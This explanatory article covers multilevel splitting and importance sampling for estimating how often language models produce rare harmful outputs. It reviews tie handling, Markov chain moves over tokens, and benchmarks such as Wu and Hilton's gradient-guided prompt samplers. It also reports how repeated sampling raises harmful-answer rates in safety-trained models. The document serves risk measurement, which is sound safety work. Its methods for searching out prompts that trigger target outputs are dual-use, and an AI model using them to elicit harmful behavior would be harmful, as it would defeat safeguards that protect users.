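# Multilevel splitting for rare language model behaviors

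## What is being estimated, and how does splitting help?

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of an event too rare to count by ordinary sampling. It expresses the small probability as a product of larger ones and estimates each factor in turn. At each stage, it copies the samples that have come closest to the event. Kahn and Harris described an early form in 1951 for simulating particle transmission, in which a particle that entered a more important region became two, each with half the weight. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) traces the idea from there to telecommunications, where engineers wanted to estimate the tiny probability that a buffer overflows. Structural engineers use a version called subset simulation to estimate how often a building would fail in an earthquake.

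Language model developers now face the same sort of question, because a harmful behavior that almost never appears in testing can still appear daily in use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a reported 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT. At that volume, a behavior with probability $10^{-6}$ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

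### Text as a random path

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The generating software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the response ends. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token (called argmax or greedy decoding), which in theory makes the output a fixed function of the prompt.

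A complete response $x=(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ to a prompt $c$ is therefore one sampled path through an enormous tree of continuations, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(x\mid c)=P(x_1\mid c)\times P(x_2\mid c,x_1)\times\cdots\times P(x_T\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}).$$

Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can compute the probability of any particular response. The probability of a behavior is much harder to compute, because it is a sum over every response that shows the behavior. A vocabulary of 48,000 tokens allows more than $10^{93}$ sequences of twenty tokens. Nobody can enumerate them, so one has to sample responses and have a judge (a classifier or another model) decide whether each finished output counts as the rare event.

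### Three probabilities under one name

Papers on rare language model behavior estimate at least three different quantities, which differ in where the randomness comes from.

In the random-prompt problem, all the randomness comes from the input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw a prompt $\mathbf{x}$ from a formally specified distribution $\mathcal{D}$, run a small model $M$ with argmax decoding, and estimate $\Pr_{\mathbf{x}\sim\mathcal{D}}[M(\mathbf{x})=t]$, the probability that the next token is a chosen target $t$. One of their eight distributions consists of the words "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by random capitals and punctuation. They chose targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, established the true values by running $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts, and allowed each estimation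 method only $2^{16}$ model calls. They care about such unlikely prompts because a one-in-a-billion prompt can become common when the input distribution shifts, and especially when an adversary chooses the inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies larger systems, estimating how often prompts from a reference distribution cause severe resource consumption in 10 open-weight and two frontier models.

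In the fixed-prompt problem, the input stays the same and the output varies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the "query-risk" of a prompt $c$ as the probability that the judge labels a response sampled from the model harmful. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the share with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe on single answers can have quite different tails. Judge errors may explain part of these increases, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one "harmful"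 answer for about 63% of requests.

The third quantity concerns a population of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, suppose that $n$ queries arrive from some distribution, and give query $i$ an "elicitation probability" $p_i$, which is just its fixed-prompt probability. They then summarize the population in three ways:

- the worst-query risk, $\max_i p_i$;
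- the behavior frequency, the fraction of queries whose $p_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$;
- the aggregate risk, $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$, the chance that at least one of the $n$ queries produces the behavior when each receives a single sampled answer.

Two sets of queries can be similar on one of these measures and very different on another. Suppose one set has 1,000 queries, of which one has $p_i=0.5$ and the rest have $p_i=0$, while a second has 1,000 queries that all have $p_i=0.0005$. The expected number of harmful answers is 0.5 in both, and the aggregate risks are fairly close, at 50% and 39%. But the worst-query risk is 0.5 in the first and 0.0005 in the second, and with $\tau=0.1$ the behavior frequencies are 0.001 and 0. Wu and Hilton's quantity is the special case of this scheme in which argmax decoding forces every $p_i$ to be 0 or 1. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the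 largest elicitation probabilities in a small set of queries to the still larger ones that a big deployment would contain, without using splitting.

When a model acts as an agent, calling tools in a loop and reading the results, some randomness comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, latency, rate limits and unstable responses from external services among the sources. Argmax decoding (temperature 0) does not remove this randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 agent runs in which results still varied between evaluations at temperature 0. For one combination of model and agent software, the variance was higher at temperature 0 (1.2%) than at temperature 0.6 (0.7%). A rare-event probability for an agent therefore depends on both the model and its environment.

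### The price of counting

Direct Monte Carlo is the obvious estimator for any of these quantities: draw $n$ independent samples and report the fraction in which the event occurs. Each sample contributes 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ of them has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

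The expected number of hits in $n$ samples is $np$, where $p$ is the probability of the event. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits however rare the event is, so for $p=10^{-6}$ it takes about $10^8$ samples. Liu and colleagues suggest on the order of $10^6$ samples for an event of probability $10^{-5}$, which would give about ten hits and a relative error of roughly 32%.

Smaller budgets tend to fail outright. A million samples of a one-in-a-million event contain no hits 37% of the time, and when $p$ is far below $1/n$, the estimate is almost always zero. As Wu and Hilton point out, such an estimate is no help in distinguishing $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Agents require even more compute. The 60,000 runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used 25.58 billion tokens, about 426,000 per run. At that rate, $10^8$ runs would need more than 40 trillion tokens.

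### The splitting identity

Splitting needs a score function $S$, a number attached to each sample that should rise as the sample nears the rare event. Suppose the event is that $S(x)$ exceeds some final threshold $L_m$. Place intermediate thresholds, called levels, below it: $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_m$, with $L_0=-\infty$. A sample above one level is automatically above all the lower ones, so

$$P(S>L_m)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(S>L_j\mid S>L_{j-1}).$$

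The factorization is exact for any choice of levels, and it helps because each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting. For instance, a probability of $10^{-6}$ can be split into six successive probabilities of one in ten.

We still need to choose the levels and obtain samples that already lie above $L_{j-1}$. Subset simulation does both as it runs. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure, which works as follows for a chosen fraction $p_0$, such as 0.1.

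1. Draw $N$ samples, or particles, from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the level at the score that separates the top tenth from the rest.
3. Drop the particles below the level and copy the survivors until there are $N$ again.
4. Change each copy at random, by moves that keep it above the level.
5. Score the new particles and return to step 2, until at least a tenth of them lie in the rare event itself.

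If the procedure has set $j$ levels by then, and $N_F$ of the $N$ particles are in the event, the estimate is $p_0^{\,j}\times N_F/N$.

Step 4 carries most of the burden. Copying alone creates duplicates, and duplicates contain no new information; the best score in the population could never rise above the best score in the first batch. The changes must also respect the original distribution, or the fractions in step 5 would estimate the wrong probabilities. Markov chain moves of the Metropolis–Hastings type satisfy this condition. From a particle $x$, propose an altered version $x'$ with some probability $k(x,x')$, then accept it with probability

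$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\eta(x')\,k(x',x)}{\eta(x)\,k(x,x')}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is the original distribution, and only if $x'$ is still above the level. Otherwise the particle stays as it was. The survivors of step 3 already follow the right conditional distribution, so the chains need no warm-up period. They do need moves of a sensible size. Bold proposals mostly fail the test and leave the particle where it stood, while timid ones pass but hardly change anything. Zuev and colleagues recommend tuning the proposals so that between 30% and 50% succeed, a rule they derived from problems with continuous variables.

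Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses its levels using the same particles that it uses to estimate the probabilities. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, prove that with many particles and under mild regularity conditions, this method has the same variance as one with fixed levels in the best possible places. The only extra work is sorting the scores. Their theorem applies to vectors of real numbers whose scores have a smooth enough distribution, so it does not cover strings of tokens.

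### What the ideal case costs

The gain is easiest to see when every particle at every level is a fresh, independent draw from the correct conditional distribution. Each factor is then a direct Monte Carlo estimate with relative variance $(1-p_j)/(Np_j)$, and for a product of independent estimates the relative variances approximately add up. With six levels of 0.1 each,

$$\text{relative variance}\approx 6\times\frac{0.9}{0.1\,N}=\frac{54}{N}.$$

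A relative error of 10% is a relative variance of 0.01, so $N=5{,}400$ particles per level are enough, or 32,400 samples in all. Direct Monte Carlo needed 100 million. The same calculation for other ways of dividing up a probability of about $10^{-6}$ shows where the saving comes from:

| Levels | Conditional probability at each | Samples per level | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct Monte Carlo) | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
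| 2 | 0.001 | 199,800 | 399,600 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

A single intermediate level cuts the number of samples needed by more than 99%. Further levels save progressively less, and Zuev and colleagues find that any $p_0$ from 0.1 to 0.3 is about equally efficient. The advantage over direct Monte Carlo grows as events become rarer. Going from $p=10^{-6}$ to $p=10^{-9}$ multiplies the samples direct Monte Carlo needs by a thousand, while splitting with $p_0=0.1$ needs only a little over twice as many, or 72,900 samples across nine levels.

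Real applications fall short of the ideal figures, sometimes by a lot. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) calls the assumption of exact conditional sampling "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint" and treats the ideal figures as the best achievable performance. Markov chain moves produce particles that resemble their parents, and Zuev and colleagues account for this by multiplying the relative variance by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ measures the correlation. With $\gamma=4$, the example needs 162,000 samples. This correction still assumes that separate chains are uncorrelated, though many of them may descend from one ancestor.

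These estimates also assume that each new particle takes one unit of work. If it took fifty moves to make a copy reasonably independent of its parent, and each move required a run of the model, 32,400 samples would require about 1.6 million runs. Direct Monte Carlo would still need about sixty times as many, but the margin is now small enough that it matters how well the moves work.

The ideal calculation assumes that levels can be placed anywhere, which requires a score that changes gradually. A judge that returns only yes or no offers no intermediate levels, and the judge in Angell and colleagues' experiments returns just five values. If the score allowed three levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1, and then left a final jump of probability 0.001, the total would rise from 32,400 samples to about 410,000, with nearly all of the variance coming from that jump. A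 smooth score can also mislead if the moves seldom reach the event from the texts that rank highest at an early level. The particles then concentrate on those texts, and the run may return an estimate that is far too low with no obvious sign of trouble.

### Altering finished text or branching unfinished text

So far a particle has been a complete object that the algorithm modifies. Bréhier and colleagues call this the static setting and contrast it with a dynamic one, in which the sample is a process that unfolds over time. In the dynamic setting, the algorithm can produce a new path above a level without a Metropolis–Hastings step, by returning to the point where an old path reached the level and randomly generating a new continuation from there. Both approaches can be applied to text.

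On the first route, the particles are finished texts, which can be prompts, responses, or both. The algorithm alters some tokens and applies the acceptance test. Because the text is complete, the score can depend on all of it and can include a judge's opinion of the outcome. But changing one token of a response changes the model's probabilities for every token after it, so the algorithm must run the model over the remainder to compute the acceptance ratio. A careless substitution also usually leaves text that the model would almost never have written. This route is a natural fit for the random-prompt problem with argmax decoding, since the output has no randomness of its own to exploit. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) took this route for image classifiers and other networks with continuous inputs in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*.

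On the second route, the particles are unfinished responses. The model writes for a while, the algorithm scores the partial texts, and the promising ones split into several copies that continue independently. This requires no acceptance test, because every token comes from the model's own distribution. The algorithm only has to track how much probability each copy represents. Glasserman and colleagues analyze how much to split simulated processes of this kind. If a path has probability $p$ of reaching the next level, it should split into about $1/p$ copies, so that on average one gets through. When $p=0.1$, that means ten copies. Twenty would double the population at each level, a 64-fold increase after six levels, and five would halve it at each level. Weighted ensemble, the method that Liu and colleagues apply to language models, avoids this growth or shrinkage by holding the population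 fixed.

Branching suits the fixed-prompt problem, and the user doesn't have to find good moves over text. But it needs a score that can distinguish which partial answers are more likely to end badly, perhaps only a few dozen tokens in, while they still look harmless. Branching also cannot revise text it has already generated. All descendants of a partial text share its opening words, so if the early selections were poor, later selections are limited to their continuations.

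## Why might results for images not carry over to text?

When Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers, they started from formal verification, which asks whether any input in some region makes a network fail. They asked instead how often a random input from the region does. For an image that the network assigns to class $c$, they drew random images $x$ from a box around it, in which every pixel may shift by up to a fixed amount. They scored each one by its margin,

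$$s(x)=\max_{i\neq c} z_i(x)-z_c(x),$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw output (logit) for class $i$. The margin is negative while class $c$ is ahead and reaches zero when another class catches up, so the rare event is $s(x)\ge 0$ and the levels climb toward zero.

Each Markov chain moved by random steps of limited size. The program kept a step if the new image was still inside the box and above the current level. It halved the step size of any chain that accepted fewer than 23.4% of its proposals and increased the step sizes of the others by 2%. If the region contains no failures, the levels keep rising forever, so a run stopped and returned zero once its running estimate fell below a preset floor.

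The comparison with direct Monte Carlo came out as follows.

| Test | Direct samples | Time, direct | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection, 6 inputs | 10 billion | about 3 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 images | 5 billion | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 images, 2 million parameters | 5 million | about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The collision network takes six numbers describing two cars and predicts whether they will crash. It came with 500 properties to check, and formal methods had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172. Direct Monte Carlo missed the eight rarest, even with 10 billion samples. Both methods returned zero for the other 328.

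The splitting estimates were also accurate wherever anyone could check them. For the collision network, that meant probabilities above about $10^{-6.5}$, where direct Monte Carlo had at least 3,000 hits. Elsewhere in the paper, the floor for the estimates is $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, and no independent check is possible near that value.

The networks tested were quick to evaluate. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per particle, each level of the collision test took ten million network evaluations, which is practical when a whole run lasts three seconds. It would be impractical for most users if each evaluation meant generating and judging a paragraph. Larger inputs also needed more moves for similar accuracy, as with CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many dimensions as MNIST images.

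### What the random walk relied on

Apart from the computation it required, the method worked because images suit a random walk. When too many proposals fail, the program can shrink the step, and a small enough change to the pixels changes the margin only slightly. The smallest change to a text replaces, inserts or deletes one token, so the step cannot shrink any further. Replacing "large" with "big" may change very little, but inserting "not" can reverse a request. The program can favor replacements with similar meanings, but then the step size depends on a measure of similarity that may not fit the model under test.

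The input distribution was also uniform over the box, so the ratio of probabilities in the Metropolis–Hastings test was always 1, and a move was rejected only if it left the box or failed to meet the level. In natural text that ratio is often tiny. If proposals are symmetric, a substitution that makes the text 10,000 times less probable passes the test on average once in 10,000 attempts. Prompts built from independently drawn random tokens avoid this problem. Nobody has a formula for the probability of the prompts that real users write. A language model can be used to approximate it, but the estimate then applies to prompts drawn from that model, not to real users' prompts.

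Webb and colleagues did not use gradients but suggested them as an improvement, because the gradient of the margin shows which way to shift every pixel at once. A language model also has gradients with respect to the vectors that represent its input tokens, but following one usually leads to a vector that matches no token. The gradient can still suggest which substitutions to try, but the program has to run the model to find out whether they work.

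The chain must also be able to reach every region where failures occur. Suppose a behavior appears in response to some French prompts and some Chinese ones. Moves that change one token at a time can get from one group to the other only through mixtures of French and Chinese, which the input distribution almost never produces. The first batch of particles may contain both languages, but if the French prompts happen to score higher at an early level, the Chinese ones die out and the moves will not bring them back. The run then estimates only the French share of the probability. Images can also have separated failure regions, but a chain can at least pass through intermediate images that are all equally likely.

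The evidence from text so far is consistent with these worries, but it comes from a different method, importance sampling over token sequences. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this method often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns zero. This shows how hard the search is, but it does not show whether splitting with well-chosen moves would do better. They instead run splitting on the model's internal activations, which are continuous.

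### Ties

Splitting ranks its particles by score, so it needs scores that differ. Two different images almost never have exactly the same margin, but two texts can easily have the same score. The judge in Angell and colleagues' experiments gives each response one of five scores, and most ordinary responses will get the lowest. Copying causes ties even when the score is a real number, because a copied text stays identical to its parent, with the same score, if every move proposed for it fails.

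Ties also become more common as a run goes on. A text with probability $10^{-12}$ is negligible in the first batch, but if it scores above a level that only $10^{-9}$ of the distribution exceeds, it should make up a thousandth of the population at that level.

Suppose that 97 of 100 particles score 0, three score higher, and the algorithm is set to keep the top tenth. The tenth-best score is 0, so the level is set to 0. Webb and colleagues' algorithm keeps every particle at or above the level, which here means all 100, so it records a factor of 1 and the next round starts where this one did. The level rises only when a round has at least ten particles above 0. If the true chance of scoring above 0 is 3% and the rounds are independent, that takes more than a thousand rounds on average. The algorithm then records a factor of at least 0.1 for a step whose real probability is at most 0.03.

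Keeping only the particles strictly above 0 gets past the plateau immediately, with a factor of 3/100, but the whole next population then descends from three ancestors. If no particle had scored above 0, the run would have ended there with an estimate of zero.

A different mistake affects versions that remove only the lowest particle at each step. With ten particles, removing one multiplies the estimate by 0.9. If four of the ten tie for lowest and the program removes all four, the factor must be 0.6, because six of the ten have passed. Recording 0.9 would make the estimate 50% too high. Removing the four one at a time, with a factor of 0.9 for each, is also wrong, because $0.9^4$ is about 0.66.

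Such errors compound over many levels. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, simulated a randomly moving point with a downward drift and estimated the probability that it reaches an upper barrier before a lower one. The correct value was $1.2\times10^{-10}$. A version that removed exactly one particle per step, even when several tied, gave $1.4\times10^{-12}$ on average, too low by a factor of about 86. A version that also let copies restart from tied positions gave about half the correct value. Both estimates were too low because mishandled ties added iterations, each of which multiplied the estimate by 0.99.

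The point's position in that experiment was a real number, so a continuous score does not prevent ties. The ties came from branching. A copy shares its parent's path up to where it splits off, and if neither later exceeds the highest position on that shared path, both have the same maximum. Two continuations of one unfinished text will tie in the same way if the algorithm ranks them by the highest score reached so far.

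Their correction is simple. Remove every particle at or below the level, however many there are, and restart the copies from the first point at which a surviving path is strictly above it. If $K$ of the $n$ particles go, multiply the estimate by

$$\frac{n-K}{n}.$$

In the example with ten particles, $K=4$ and the factor is 0.6. If all $n$ particles tie below the target, the run ends with an estimate of zero, and the average over many runs is correct only if it includes those zeros.

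Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, derives the same factor for fresh particles drawn from the conditional distribution, and also gives an alternative that breaks ties at random. Each sample gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm compares these numbers when two scores are equal. Among the 100 particles above, the top tenth is then the three high scorers and seven randomly chosen zeros, so the factor is 0.1 and the level moves. About 30% of the next population should score above 0, so one more step gets past the plateau.

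The lottery corrects the arithmetic and keeps ten ancestors instead of three, but it doesn't show which of the texts that score 0 are close to failing. If only one text in a million scores above 0, the moves still have to find such a text by chance, which takes roughly as much compute as direct Monte Carlo.

### Which guarantees need a continuous score

An estimator is unbiased if its results average to the true probability over many runs. Bréhier and colleagues' 2014 proof that adaptive splitting is unbiased assumes a continuous score distribution, which rules out ties. They then relax this assumption, because the algorithm never has to rank particles that are already in the rare event. All texts that get a judge's final "yes" can therefore share one score, as long as no lower score has positive probability. Even this weaker condition strictly fails for text, because there are only countably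 many texts and every score they receive has positive probability. The failure matters in practice when a single score holds a noticeable share of the probability at some level.

Other results don't need continuity:

| Method | Continuous score needed? | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive levels, exact conditional draws (Bréhier and colleagues) | Yes, below the target | – |
| Adaptive levels, exact conditional draws, corrected for ties (Walter) | No | A record of how often each score repeats, or random tie-breaking |
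| Adaptive levels, branching paths (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues) | No | Removal of all tied particles, restarts strictly above the level |
| Fixed levels, Markov chain moves | No | Levels chosen before the run, moves that preserve each conditional distribution |

The result for branching paths applies to language models. It covers any Markov chain, meaning a process whose next step depends only on its current state, and text generation is one if the state is the whole text so far. The result holds for any score function and any number of particles, so a poor score increases the variance but does not bias the estimate.

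It does not cover finished texts altered by Markov chain moves. With adaptive levels, such moves introduce a bias that disappears only as the number of moves grows without limit. Fixing the levels in advance, perhaps after a trial run, avoids this bias. If a judge gives only five possible scores, those scores can more or less serve as the levels. With fixed levels, the product of the measured fractions is right on average, even if the scores tie and the chains barely move, because the moves preserve the conditional distribution at each level.

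An unbiased method can still give most users an underestimate, for example if one run in a thousand returns a huge estimate and the others return something too small. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues saw a milder form of this in two-dimensional simulations. Different score functions gave confidence intervals that did not overlap until the number of runs was large, although the true averages were identical. They suggest repeating the estimate with another score function and distrusting both answers if they disagree.

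### Splitting already counts discrete things

Splitting works on problems that consist entirely of discrete choices, so discreteness alone can't be what keeps it from working on text. Reuven Rubinstein's cloning method and Botev and Kroese's generalized splitting both use it to count the solutions of combinatorial problems. They estimate the tiny probability that a candidate drawn uniformly at random is a solution, then multiply by the known number of candidates.

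Dupuis, Kaynar and colleagues (2011) applied this to a puzzle with 122 true-or-false variables and 515 clauses in *Counting with Combined Splitting and Capture-Recapture Methods*. Each clause gives required values for three variables, and at least one of the three must match. There are $2^{122}$, or about $5\times10^{36}$, possible assignments. Using the number of satisfied clauses as the score and 25,000 particles for most of each run, they estimated that about 1.44 million assignments satisfy every clause, with a relative error of 18% over ten runs. A random assignment therefore satisfies every clause with a probability of roughly $3\times10^{-31}$. They also tested a smaller problem, counting the graphs with a given pattern of connections. Ten runs averaged 7,312, and the exact answer was 7,392.

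Whole-number scores tie constantly, so Dupuis and colleagues keep every tied particle and record the fraction that actually passed. They aimed for 10% per level, but in one run the fractions ranged from 31.5% to 0.6%. The lowest was for the final step, from 514 satisfied clauses to all 515.

A smoother score did worse in Walter's results on a similar puzzle, which had 75 variables, 325 clauses and a probability of about $6\times10^{-20}$. His tie-corrected estimator had a relative error of about 18%, using about 170,000 samples per run. A competing method that replaced the clause count with a continuous score had an error of 33% with a similar number of samples, although its theoretical error was 12%. Walter's explanation is that smoothing can make the conditional distributions harder to sample. For text, this suggests that good moves matter more than a finely graded score.

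Good moves are easy to find in these puzzles. Each variable appears in about 13 of the 515 clauses on average, so flipping one usually leaves most of the score unchanged. All assignments are equally likely and none is malformed. The programs use a Gibbs move, which takes one variable, checks which of its two values would keep the assignment at or above the level, and picks at random among those that do, so no proposal is rejected.

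The same move on a token from a vocabulary of 48,000 would involve checking 48,000 values. Each would need its own run of the model and a new score, and nearly all of them would produce text that no one would write.

The puzzles also have a built-in score, the number of clauses an assignment satisfies. An assignment that satisfies 514 of 515 clauses violates exactly one, and an assignment that satisfies all 515 is a solution by definition. There is no comparable count of the conditions a polite refusal still has to meet before it becomes a harmful answer, so any intermediate score relies on someone's guess about what leads to one. Even with these advantages, the chains can get stuck, and Walter started each one from a randomly chosen member of the stored population to keep them away from local maxima.

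## How can a Markov chain move through text?

Splitting over finished text can use any move that preserves the right distribution, but it needs moves that take less computation than checking every token in the vocabulary.

### The distribution a move has to preserve

At level $L$, the particles should follow the original distribution $\eta$ restricted to texts that score at least $L$:

$$\eta_L(x)=\frac{\eta(x)\,\mathbf 1[S(x)\ge L]}{P(S\ge L)}.$$

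The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator is unknown, since it is the kind of probability that splitting is used to estimate. Metropolis–Hastings doesn't need it, because the method uses only ratios of target probabilities, in which the denominator cancels.

Suppose the algorithm proposes a move from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $k(x,x')$ and accepts it with probability $a(x,x')$. The chain preserves $\eta_L$ if, for every pair of texts, as much probability flows one way as the other:

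$$\eta_L(x)\,k(x,x')\,a(x,x')=\eta_L(x')\,k(x',x)\,a(x',x).$$

This condition is known as detailed balance. Let $R$ be the ratio of $\eta_L(x')k(x',x)$ to $\eta_L(x)k(x,x')$, and set $a(x,x')=\min\{1,R\}$. If $R<1$, the left side becomes $\eta_L(x')k(x',x)$. The reverse move has ratio $1/R>1$, so it always succeeds, and the right side has the same value. The unknown denominator cancels from $R$, and the current text already meets the level, which leaves the acceptance rule of subset simulation:

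$$a(x,x')=\mathbf 1[S(x')\ge L]\;\min\left\{1,\frac{\eta(x')\,k(x',x)}{\eta(x)\,k(x,x')}\right\}.$$

The two factors can be tested in either order. Parulekar and Liu check the score first. When scoring requires running the model and computing the ratio does not, testing the ratio first takes less compute, because only the proposals that pass need to be scored.

Detailed balance keeps a correctly distributed population correctly distributed, but it doesn't guarantee that a chain will travel far from where it started. How far it travels depends on the proposals.

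### Changing the tokens of a prompt

The simplest proposal picks a position $i$ at random and replaces its token. Suppose the prompt's tokens are independent, with distribution $\eta_i$ at position $i$. If the replacement also comes from $\eta_i$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\eta_i(x'_i)\,\eta_i(x_i)}{\eta_i(x_i)\,\eta_i(x'_i)}=1,$$

and the move succeeds whenever the new prompt meets the level.

Tokens in natural language are not independent, so the counterpart of this move is a Gibbs update, which draws the new token from its distribution given all the others. A left-to-right model does not provide that distribution directly, but a masked language model such as BERT, which learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, provides something close to it in a single run.

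The distributions that BERT gives for different blanks are not consistent with any single distribution over whole texts. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, 2026) changed two tokens of a text in either order and added up the changes in log-probability. If the model's predictions came from such a distribution, both orders would give the same total. In five masked models the totals differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average, or roughly a factor of two in the odds. For GPT-2, a left-to-right model, the difference was exactly zero. Repeatedly filling blanks with BERT therefore samples from a distribution that nobody has specified. The remedy is to use BERT only for proposals and to compute $\eta$ in the acceptance test with a left-to-right model.

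Replacing tokens cannot change a prompt's length, so *BayesPrompt* (2026) also inserts and deletes them in its search for readable prompts that fit a given answer. It draws each new token either from an ordinary model, given the preceding tokens, or from a reverse model, given the answer and the tokens that follow. A prompt of $n$ tokens has $n+1$ places for an insertion, and the deletion that undoes it picks one of $n+1$ tokens. If insertions and deletions are proposed equally often, the two factors of $1/(n+1)$ cancel from the acceptance ratio, which then depends only on the change in the text's probability and the probability of proposing the inserted token.

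### Swaps that follow the gradient

Random replacements waste many model runs when only a few tokens would raise the score. Wu and Hilton use gradients to find promising ones in a method called Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS). To find prompts that produce a target token $t$, they sample from a distribution that favors a high logit $z_t$ for that token:

$$q(x)\propto \eta(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/\tau}.$$

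The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the logit counts. Each step of the chain goes as follows.

1. Pick a position $i$ at random.
2. Compute the gradient of $z_t$ at that position. It gives a number $g_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, which is a linear guess at how placing $v$ there would affect the logit.
3. Draw the replacement with probability proportional to $\eta_i(v)\,e^{g_v/\tau}$.
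4. Run the model on the new prompt, compute its gradient too, and accept the swap with probability $\min\{1,R\}$, where

$$R=\frac{\eta_i(x'_i)}{\eta_i(x_i)}\;e^{(z_t(x')-z_t(x))/\tau}\;\frac{k(x',x)}{k(x,x')}.$$

Wu and Hilton run 32 such chains in parallel for 3,072 steps and discard the first 1,024. They then average the weight $\eta(x)/q(x)$ over the remaining prompts, counting a prompt as zero if the model does not output $t$. They estimate the missing constant in $q$ from the same samples.

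Their other sampler, independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), needs no Markov chain. It adjusts each position separately, drawing token $v$ with probability proportional to $\eta_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/\tau}$, where $s_i(v)$ is the average gradient over prompts drawn from the adjusted distribution. Because this definition is circular, the program starts with $s_i=0$ and alternates between drawing 256 prompts and updating the averages, 256 times. Every prompt is an independent draw with a known probability. But unlike MHIS, ITGIS cannot favor a combination of tokens, which matters if, for example, the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match.

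MHIS and ITGIS are both importance samplers that use no levels and copy no particles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, notes in its summary that adaptive multilevel splitting could be modified for the same problem, though it would still have to find prompts that produce the target.

A splitting method could borrow the gradient swap, but probably with a weaker gradient. The reason is clearest if we imagine a model whose logit is exactly a sum of one contribution per token. In that case $R=1$ under MHIS, so every swap succeeds. With the same proposals and the level-restricted target $\eta_L$, the ratio becomes

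$$e^{-(z_t(x')-z_t(x))/\tau}.$$

A swap that raises the logit by $3\tau$ would then be accepted only 5% of the time. The target $\eta_L$ gives no extra weight to texts far above the level, so the acceptance test has to correct for the proposal's bias toward them. A larger $\tau$ in the proposal leads to fewer rejections while still steering the chain away from swaps that would fall below the level.

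### Checking the samplers against known answers

Wu and Hilton's benchmark uses three transformers, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions produce prompts of 21 to 34 tokens:

- hexadecimal strings
- capitalized words from Python code
- Python code that ends with a colon
- Python code that starts with "if"
- capitals and punctuation after "He screamed" or "She screamed"
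- English words
- Spanish words
- a pattern such as "A for American R for Return", in which each word must start with the given letter

The random tokens are independent of one another in all eight distributions. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four and kept the last four for the final test. Most combinations of model and distribution have 256 target tokens.

The reference values come from $2^{32}$ random prompts, which yield only about four hits for a target with probability $10^{-9}$. The reference value for such a target therefore has a relative error of nearly 50%.

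To score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$. It is zero for a perfect estimate and punishes underestimates more than overestimates. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
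| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A method whose estimates were always about four times too low, or always about eleven times too high, would have a loss of 1.5. ITGIS gets worse as the models get deeper, and Wu and Hilton suggest that interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Individual losses vary widely around the averages. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for the "A for American" prompts and 2.19 for Spanish.

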